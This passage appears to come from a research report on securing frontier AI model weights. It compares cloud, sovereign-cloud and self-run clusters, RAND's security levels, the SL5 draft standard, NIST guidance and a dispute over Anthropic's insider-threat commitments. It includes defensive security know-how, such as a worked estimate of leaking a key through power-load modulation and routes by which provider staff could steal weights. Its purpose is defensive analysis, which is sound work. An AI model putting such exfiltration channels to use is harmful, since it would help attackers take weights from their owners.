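Rules on ownership and staff determine who may give orders to the operator. In France, for instance, Google may hold no more than 24% of the shares or votes in S3NS. This limit makes it harder for a US court or agency to obtain data by giving orders to Google, but it would not prevent the French government from giving orders to S3NS.

None of these rules restricts which way data travels. Suppose a developer trains a model at S3NS, and an intruder steals an engineer's password and copies the weights to an outside server over the developer's own internet connection. The Boundary Proxy would not stop this, because it sits between S3NS and Google, not between the developer and the internet. Amazon's European cloud has the same limitation. Cloud Security Alliance's *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud* notes that Amazon's separate clouds can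 still reach each other over the internet.

A developer could build an inward boundary around its own cluster inside one of these clouds, but it would need the local operator's cooperation, just as it would need Amazon's or Google's in their clouds. A smaller operator whose business is keeping the hyperscaler out might be more willing to cooperate. However, S3NS offered no managed AI services when it received its qualification.

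### A cluster the developer runs itself

A developer that runs its own machines can put the whole control plane inside the boundary. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on its own clusters, and Google trains Gemini in its own data centers. xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, built Colossus to train its own models and reported in 2025 that it had 200,000 accelerators there. No other company's control plane is involved when SpaceX trains its own model there, but SpaceX is the provider when Anthropic rents the same machines.

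The developer has to replace everything the cloud company did. It needs a scheduler to assign jobs, a private network for the baseboard management controllers, storage, a login system, and monitoring to find broken machines. All of these can exchange data freely inside the boundary. Engineers can read complete error messages at terminals in the building without sending any out.

A diode at the edge can then admit training data, software and firmware. Chip and network equipment suppliers do not need live reports to keep the machines running, though they may ask for logs when something fails. The developer can keep enough spare servers inside to replace broken ones, and can destroy failed disks instead of returning them under warranty.

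A cluster's power use reveals a little about the work it is doing, and a diode cannot block this. Suppose the power company or landlord reads one meter for the whole cluster every 15 minutes, and a malicious program can set the load to any of about 1,000 levels, so that each reading carries about ten bits. A terabyte of weights would take about 23 million years to leak, but a 256-bit key would take only six and a half hours. The developer could smooth the load with batteries, or keep every encrypted copy of the weights inside the boundary so that an outsider with the key would have no weights to decrypt.

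A developer that leases its building gives the landlord some of the powers a cloud provider would have. The landlord may control the doors, the cooling and the ducts where fiber enters, even if its staff have no login to the machines. The developer can reduce this risk with locked cages, its own guards and regular checks for new cables. If the developer also leases the servers, their owner would normally expect to keep out-of-band access for repairs, so the contract would have to transfer the management controllers and their passwords to the developer.

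A developer that runs its own cluster removes the provider as a potential attacker, but its security may not improve, partly because it must trust its own staff more. An engineer who controls both the scheduler and the boundary can do what a provider insider could do in a provider's cloud. The developer might also write worse management software than a hyperscaler that has spent years restricting its own operators. It would still need to require two people for dangerous commands and keep the staff who maintain the diode separate from those who handle the weights.

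### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

A developer can also place a copy of its model on a machine that a government laboratory runs. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Scientists there and at two other US nuclear weapons laboratories would share it. Los Alamos has since moved Venado to a classified network.

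The laboratory, not OpenAI or Microsoft, controls the machine and the building, and it can keep the model running without sending usage data to a cloud provider. OpenAI has to rely on the laboratory to protect the copy, much as Anthropic relies on the operators of classified networks that run Claude Gov.

Venado has 2,560 of NVIDIA's combined processor and accelerator chips, which is plenty for running a model but less than a sixth of the number Meta used to train Llama 3.1. The installation shows that a frontier developer will hand over weights to an isolated site it does not operate, but it gives no evidence about training there.

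### The arrangements compared

The table assumes an inward diode at the edge of the cluster. "Required outbound flows" are the data the operator needs to manage or bill the system, excluding the answers and finished weights that the tenant may want to send out. The accelerator counts are the largest given above, not limits on what a company could build.

| Arrangement | Who operates the control plane | Required outbound flows | Physical custody | Largest documented accelerator count | Could a diode fit? |
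|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved cluster in a provider's data center | Provider | Fault reports, command results, usage records | Provider | Nearly 500,000 (Project Rainier) | Only if the provider redesigns its management systems |
| AWS Outposts | Amazon, from the parent Region | Monitoring data, metering records, resource names | Customer | None published | No; the customer can cap the link's speed |
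| AWS AI Factories | Amazon, through the parent Region | Management data; no full list published | Customer's building, with Amazon's staff operating the machines | "Thousands" | Not as Amazon now describes it |
| Azure Local, air-gapped option | Customer | Support logs by hand, when needed; no live meter | Customer | None published | Yes |
| Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped | Google or a partner, on site | Billing totals, and fault reports when needed | Customer's site, with the operator's access | None published | Yes, with the operator's agreement |
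| S3NS | S3NS | Data that S3NS approves for Google | S3NS | None published | Around a tenant's cluster, if S3NS redesigns its management |
| Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon's European staff | Reports within the cloud; some metrics leave the EU | Amazon | None published | Only if Amazon redesigns its management systems |
| Self-run cluster | Developer | None to a cloud provider; electricity use stays visible | Developer, sometimes with a landlord | 200,000 (Colossus, when its owner uses it) | Yes |
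| Model installed at Los Alamos | Laboratory | None to a cloud provider | Laboratory | 2,560 (Venado) | Yes, if the laboratory agrees |

The products that could most easily work behind a diode have no published record of use at frontier scale. A control plane for hundreds of thousands of accelerators has to track far more machines and handle far more faults than one virtual appliance could. But size alone does not require the control plane to sit outside the boundary. SpaceX manages its own large cluster, and Amazon and Microsoft run complete local control planes in their classified regions. If a hyperscaler offered an AI developer a complete local control plane, it would have to give up remote management of some of its most expensive machines and keep more engineers on site to repair them.

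## Expert judgement: security standards, company commitments and their critics

A developer would have little reason to ask a hyperscaler to give up remote management unless it feared attackers that ordinary cloud security cannot stop. In its report on protecting model weights, the US research organization RAND (2024) sorts attackers and defenses into five levels, a scale commonly used to judge such threats.

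### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers and the experts they consulted defined five grades of attacker, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced state operations. They then listed ways to steal weights and estimated which attackers could use each one. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 methods in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Irregular was called Pattern Labs when it published *Confidential Inference Systems* with Anthropic.

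Each security level (SL) describes a defense that should hold against one grade of attacker. According to *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, SL1 stops amateurs, SL3 stops cybercrime groups or insiders, and SL5 is for a developer that has become a state's priority target. The speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 or settling into SL3, and that a few might be starting on SL4. No developer had publicly confirmed this.

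RAND based its security levels on structured opinion from interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom were working at frontier AI companies. It listed a method of attack if the method had succeeded in the real world, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several testified that it had happened in secret. The feasibility scores are rounded averages, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods. RAND also cited press reports of leaked models from Meta and the French developer Mistral, and judged that at least one was a leading model when it leaked.

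Two of RAND's assumptions matter for a one-way boundary. It expected frontier models to take up terabytes, which makes copying easier to notice or prevent, though compression weakens this advantage. It also assumed that developers must keep their models available online, which limits how far they can isolate them.

RAND has since applied the same approach to algorithmic insights, the techniques that improve models or make them cheaper to train. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that an insight can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. An egress limit that would delay the theft of weights for years would do little to protect an insight that fits on one page. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also expect some measures at their top two levels may need government help.

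### The SL5 draft: an air gap with capped enclaves inside

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned RAND's highest security level, SL5, into a list of requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that includes security engineers from AI companies and data center operators. Version 0.1 of the standard, from March 2026, concentrates on work that takes years, such as constructing buildings and designing chips. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

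Security Level 5 (SL5) is meant to withstand an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of anything public, several years to work and up to $1 billion. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology's page for the project, acknowledges that current best practice at AI companies does not reach SL5. It also says that, on the present path, AI will probably automate AI research before any developer reaches that level.

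The design has two boundaries. The outer one surrounds the "SL5 Network", where the developer trains models and uses them internally. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit all external network connections to it. The network may link several sites, but only through at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers. Inside the network are "Weight Enclaves", which hold the protected models and every system that needs direct access to their weights.

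Each enclave must be in a single facility, and no network may connect one enclave directly to another. Data transfers too large for an enclave's outbound limit must use encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this could make training across several sites infeasible. As a speculative example, they suggest that sites might exchange updates once a day on disks carried between them.

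Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, and engineers may not write and run code there interactively. The rest of the SL5 Network is less strict, and an AI model can write and run experiments there without full human review if the experiments run in a confined environment.

#### Why the enclave has a cap instead of a diode

Hardware must limit how fast data can leave an enclave, so that even an undetected thief cannot get the weights out in a useful time. Researchers outside the enclave need answers from the model, so the hardware still lets some data out, whereas an inward diode would block it all.

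Thiergart and colleagues leave each developer to calculate its own cap from the size of its model and the attackers it expects. They state that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and that a developer needs other controls if it isn't. A cap cannot protect encryption keys, which are far too small, so Thiergart and colleagues require the accelerator to keep them in separate storage that the host computer cannot read.

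They also suggest ways to keep the output small. The enclave can remove a model's reasoning text before releasing the answer, or combine many results into one. A powerful model could send out only the outline of an experiment, and a less capable model outside the enclave could write the code.

Incoming data gets more scrutiny than a diode alone would provide. It must wait in a physically separate staging area until automated tools have screened it for content designed to corrupt or manipulate a model. People then review anything the tools quarantine. Thiergart and colleagues do not require a diode between the staging area and the SL5 Network, but a developer could add one there, since approved files only need to move inward.

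The outer boundary rules out selling access to a protected model over the internet, because the SL5 Network may contain nothing that the public can reach. RAND had assumed that developers could not accept this restriction. Thiergart and colleagues write mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research, and they expect such a company to gain more from using the model internally than from selling access.

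#### What this means for a rented cluster

The draft does not directly address hyperscalers' control planes, but an ordinary one would appear to break its rules. This is an inference from two requirements: the SL5 Network may have no external connections, and any system with network access to protected information must be in a "Red Zone", a hardened area modeled on the rooms where US agencies handle intelligence secrets. A hyperscaler's control plane normally runs outside the tenant's area, serves other customers and can send commands to the machines that hold the weights.

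A provider might reply that its control plane can start and stop a server but cannot read the weights. That could answer the Red Zone rule, but it would not answer the ban on external connections, which applies whatever the connection carries. The ban would also stop a live billing feed, however small.

The draft does not require the developer to own the machines. A provider could comply by installing a complete control plane inside the protected buildings, as Amazon and Microsoft do in classified regions. The table compares the main rules with ordinary practice, and its last column is again an inference.

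| SL5 draft rule | Ordinary rented cluster | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| No external network connections | The provider manages servers from outside | The control plane moves inside the boundary |
| Systems with network access to protected information stay in Red Zones | Provider engineers may work from distant offices | Engineers who need such access work on site |
| Only tested, signed code in enclaves | Amazon signs firmware updates and installs them without a tenant's approval step | The developer tests each update before it enters |
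| Unescorted entry only for people with the highest clearance, and always in pairs | The provider decides who enters | The developer clears the technicians or escorts them |
| Hardware caps the outflow from enclaves | The provider's equipment enforces any cap | The developer controls or inspects the capping device |

The draft's rules on acquiring systems and services mostly concern hardware. Developers must write security features into their contracts for accelerators before the chipmaker finishes the design. They must also test components for counterfeits and screen the people who develop critical parts. The draft is built on NIST's general catalog of controls but omits the catalog's separate entry for external services, SA-9.

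That omission does not exempt cloud providers. The draft covers only part of what SL5 will need, and Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the full standard on the Defense Department's rules for level 6 clouds. Those rules already require developers to assess all suppliers continuously and pass security terms down to subcontractors. Someone with the highest clearance must constantly escort any vendor who lacks it, and everything the vendor does must be logged. A future version of the standard could specify whether a provider may run the control plane inside the boundary.

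The developer would have less power to enforce these rules than the government has over its clouds. Under the draft, the developer's own security chief certifies the buildings. Thiergart and colleagues question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance. They are also unsure whether private background checks can ever be good enough against a determined state.

### NIST's draft: more monitoring, and an optional speed limit

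The US government's guidance is at an earlier stage. NIST published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) in July and invited comments until September 25. It covers only the computing environment, leaving buildings, staff and the wider supply chain to other work.

Guo and Tomlinson divide a data center into zones for computing, storage, access and management. The management zone contains the schedulers and monitoring tools, and connects to each server's baseboard management controller through an out-of-band network. They warn that these controllers can change firmware and startup settings, and that attackers have found ways to move from the controllers into the host machine. They treat the management zone as a necessary part of the data center and do not ask operators to separate it from the tenant's weights.

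The draft comes closest to describing a one-way boundary in a single sentence about gateways, which says that some high-security data centers can limit the rate at which data enters and leaves. The draft gives no figure for this limit, does not require it to be in hardware and does not specify who should control it. It also mentions that protecting sensitive training data sometimes calls for an air gap.

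Most of Guo and Tomlinson's advice would increase the flow of management data. They want extensive logging, continuous monitoring and real-time compliance results, partly to catch people stealing models. If the operator's security team works outside the boundary, all of those records have to cross it. A developer could reconcile this advice with the SL5 draft by putting the security team inside the boundary. Training across several data centers is harder to reconcile with the draft, which might make it impossible. Guo and Tomlinson describe such training as a way to get past the power and cooling limits of one site, with security risks to manage.

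They describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in the tenant's relationship with the provider. Users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights protected, and operators have to guard against malicious code from their own tenants. They recommend confidential computing partly because it is meant to keep data from the operator. They do not address the physical attacks that the chipmakers exclude.

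The NIST guidance is voluntary. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), observes that it emphasizes operators' duties more than tenants', and that earlier NIST documents have ended up in government contracts. If this one does too, a tenant might get stronger commitments from providers without negotiating them alone. Existing standards may not be enough. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* surveys widely used ones, including NIST's general catalog, to find where their assumptions fail for AI.

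### The field-wide agenda and its secure weight module

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked which security work should come first in *AI Security Priorities*, a study led by Irregular and RAND. They interviewed five experts and listed 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society then added ideas and rated each project's importance. Seven more experts estimated how hard the projects would be.

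Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, behind a national strategy for deterring theft, better sharing of threat information and permission systems for AI agents. The experts agreed more about its importance than about that of any other project in the published table of 20. It had the lowest cost-effectiveness score in that table, 0.02, compared with 2.29 for the top project.

The difference comes from the formula used by Gekker and colleagues, which divides a project's importance by its difficulty and then by the number of existing efforts plus one. A difficult project that many groups are already working on therefore scores low, even if everyone considers it essential. The low score suggests that one more project would add little for the effort, and does not mean that the experts thought the technology would fail.

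Small differences in the importance ranking mean little. Gekker and colleagues converted ratings of one to five into points, with a four counting as 10 and a five as 100. With 14 raters, one person changing a four to a five would raise a project's average by more than six points, which is larger than the gap of about four points between confidential computing and first place.

The paper discloses its authors' commercial interests. Three authors work for Irregular, which sells the kind of testing and auditing that the paper recommends. Two of them co-founded the company and own shares in it. Irregular's staff also helped design the method. Another author co-founded a company that makes monitoring tools for AI agents. RAND had independent reviewers check whether these interests had influenced the recommendations. Irregular does not appear to have a similar stake in confidential computing hardware,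 so the conflict matters less for the ranking of that hardware than for the advice on audits.

Gekker and colleagues do not think today's trusted execution environments can withstand sustained attacks by the most capable states. These environments depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one could expose the weights. As a long-term alternative, they propose a secure weight module, a sealed device that stores a model and performs all of the model's computation inside.

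The module would work roughly like this:

1. The device proves to the developer that it is genuine and correctly configured.
2. The developer loads the weights into a section of memory that accepts them once.
3. A user's question enters a separate section of memory.
4. Fixed circuits run the model. The device has no operating system, hypervisor or general-purpose commands that an intruder could use to copy the weights.
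5. The answer leaves through a narrow interface, which might release only the most likely words and withhold the model's reasoning.
6. If the device detects tampering, it erases its secrets.

A provider could power such a module, carry messages to and from it and switch it off without being able to read the model. Because the boundary would be around the device, the control plane could stay outside it. This would suit a rented data center much better than an air gap around the whole cluster. The model's answers would still reveal some information about it, and nobody yet has a proven way to limit that leakage.

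No finished module exists. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates of 18 months to four years to develop tamper resistance against states, and expect the complete module to take several years. It would only run trained models, so a developer would still have to train them elsewhere, and they note that most current work on confidential computing also neglects training.

### Does a cloud company count as an insider?

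In a public dispute in November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that an AI company's weights are at most as secure as the compute provider whose data centres hold them. He concluded that Anthropic was probably breaching its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more dangerous.

The policy's ASL-3 standard promised strong protection against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams. Habryka pointed out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered Claude in many regions, so copies of the weights were presumably in many of their ordinary data centers. A senior executive at one of these companies could order a team to steal the weights. The team could alter the access logs, or divert a new Claude server to a machine it controlled, and then extract the weights from memory. Habryka took Anthropic's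 own paper on confidential inference as a sign that data centers did not yet have the protections to prevent this.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, denied a breach. He said that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud where it deployed models and had made no exceptions, but that he could not discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that a May 2025 change to the policy addressed the objection. That change excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 had to stop.

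The argument then became about who counted as an insider. Habryka had taken the word to mean Anthropic's own staff. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, thought it could naturally include people at partner companies who had authorized access. He considered Habryka's scenario outside the policy's scope and doubted that cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners. For models at that level, he was mainly worried about terrorists acting alone or in small groups.

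The policy's wording did not fully support either man. It defined a sophisticated insider as someone with access to "systems that process model weights", which could cover many data center employees. Karnofsky said he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and did not know why the text was worded differently. Habryka answered that under this narrower meaning, most data center managers and executives would not be excluded as insiders, so the promise would still apply.

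Habryka's numbers were guesses, and he presented them that way:

- He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of the theft at about 50%.
- He put the chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%.
- He estimated that the broad definition of a sophisticated insider covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, when he had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky disputed that thousands of people at partners had authorized access to weights.
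- He was about 75% confident that a neutral judge would prefer his reading of the policy.

Critics replied that such a theft would be a serious crime and that a cloud company would lose far more than it could gain. That makes an order from an executive unlikely, but Anthropic's promise was about how well its defenses would hold, not how likely an attack was. Another participant cited Amazon's Nitro design and the NCC Group review as evidence that physical access does not give staff access to data. The review supports the claim that ordinary staff logins do not give access to data, but it excluded physical security, which Habryka's scenario depended on.

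Habryka's reading of the promise seems more natural, because a reader would expect "corporate espionage teams" to include the companies with the easiest access. It is much less clear whether Anthropic broke the promise, because neither side published evidence about the machines that held Claude. Karnofsky guessed that staff without authorized access would find theft difficult, but said he was not confident of it. Anthropic's later deal with SpaceX makes the question more pressing, since a direct competitor now runs some of Anthropic's machines.

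### What companies promise about partners' data centers

The dispute concerned version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced with version 3. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. This requirement made Anthropic responsible for the result, but it did not give outsiders access to the documents or require a partner to let anyone inspect its control plane.

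Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework called for confidential computing for the highest-risk models, according to Gekker and colleagues. Google owns both Gemini and the data centers, so it can impose such a rule on its own staff. The problem of an outside provider arises when Google hosts another company's model, such as Claude.

Gekker and colleagues also report that OpenAI has called for chipmakers and others to extend trusted computing to AI accelerators. This call does not commit OpenAI's suppliers to anything. OpenAI rents from at least six cloud companies, and each would need its own arrangements for keys, staff access and management traffic. To bind its partners, a tenant has to write these arrangements into its contracts.

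### Where expert advice and provider claims conflict

Thiergart and colleagues assume that a sufficiently capable attacker will take over the host, and they require accelerators that keep the weights safe when that happens. They do not dispute Amazon's claim that its staff cannot get into Nitro hosts. A tenant can give Amazon's design considerable weight if the worry is a curious technician, but needs to assume the host will be taken over if the worry is a state.

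The disagreement over physical attacks is more direct. Intel and AMD place attacks like TEE.fail outside the scope of their protections, but Thiergart and colleagues require tamper protection wherever an accelerator holds unencrypted data. They list the availability of suitable chips as an open question. A provider using today's hardware could therefore follow all of its manufacturer's guidance and still fall short of SL5.

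Providers have a good argument for remote management, which lets them repair a security flaw on thousands of machines quickly. A closed cluster has to wait while its staff test the fix and bring it in. Closing the cluster gives outsiders fewer ways to reach the flaw in the meantime, but a malicious program already inside could still exploit it. None of these expert documents measures which risk is greater.

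The experts' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the same people contributed to the documents. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav co-wrote both RAND's 2024 report and the field-wide agenda. RAND and the SL5 Task Force both thank Clinton and Phil Venables, a former security chief of Google Cloud. These experts know the systems well, and some know facts that their employers do not publish. Their judgement can identify likely routes for a theft, but it does not establish whether a particular rented cluster is safe.

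That takes a test on the cluster itself. The NIST control behind the SL5 draft's outbound cap also requires organizations to test whether data can get out. A tenant could ask for a contractual right to run such tests, using dummy weights and including the provider's management link. Most of the published tests and reviews of cloud security have left that link out.
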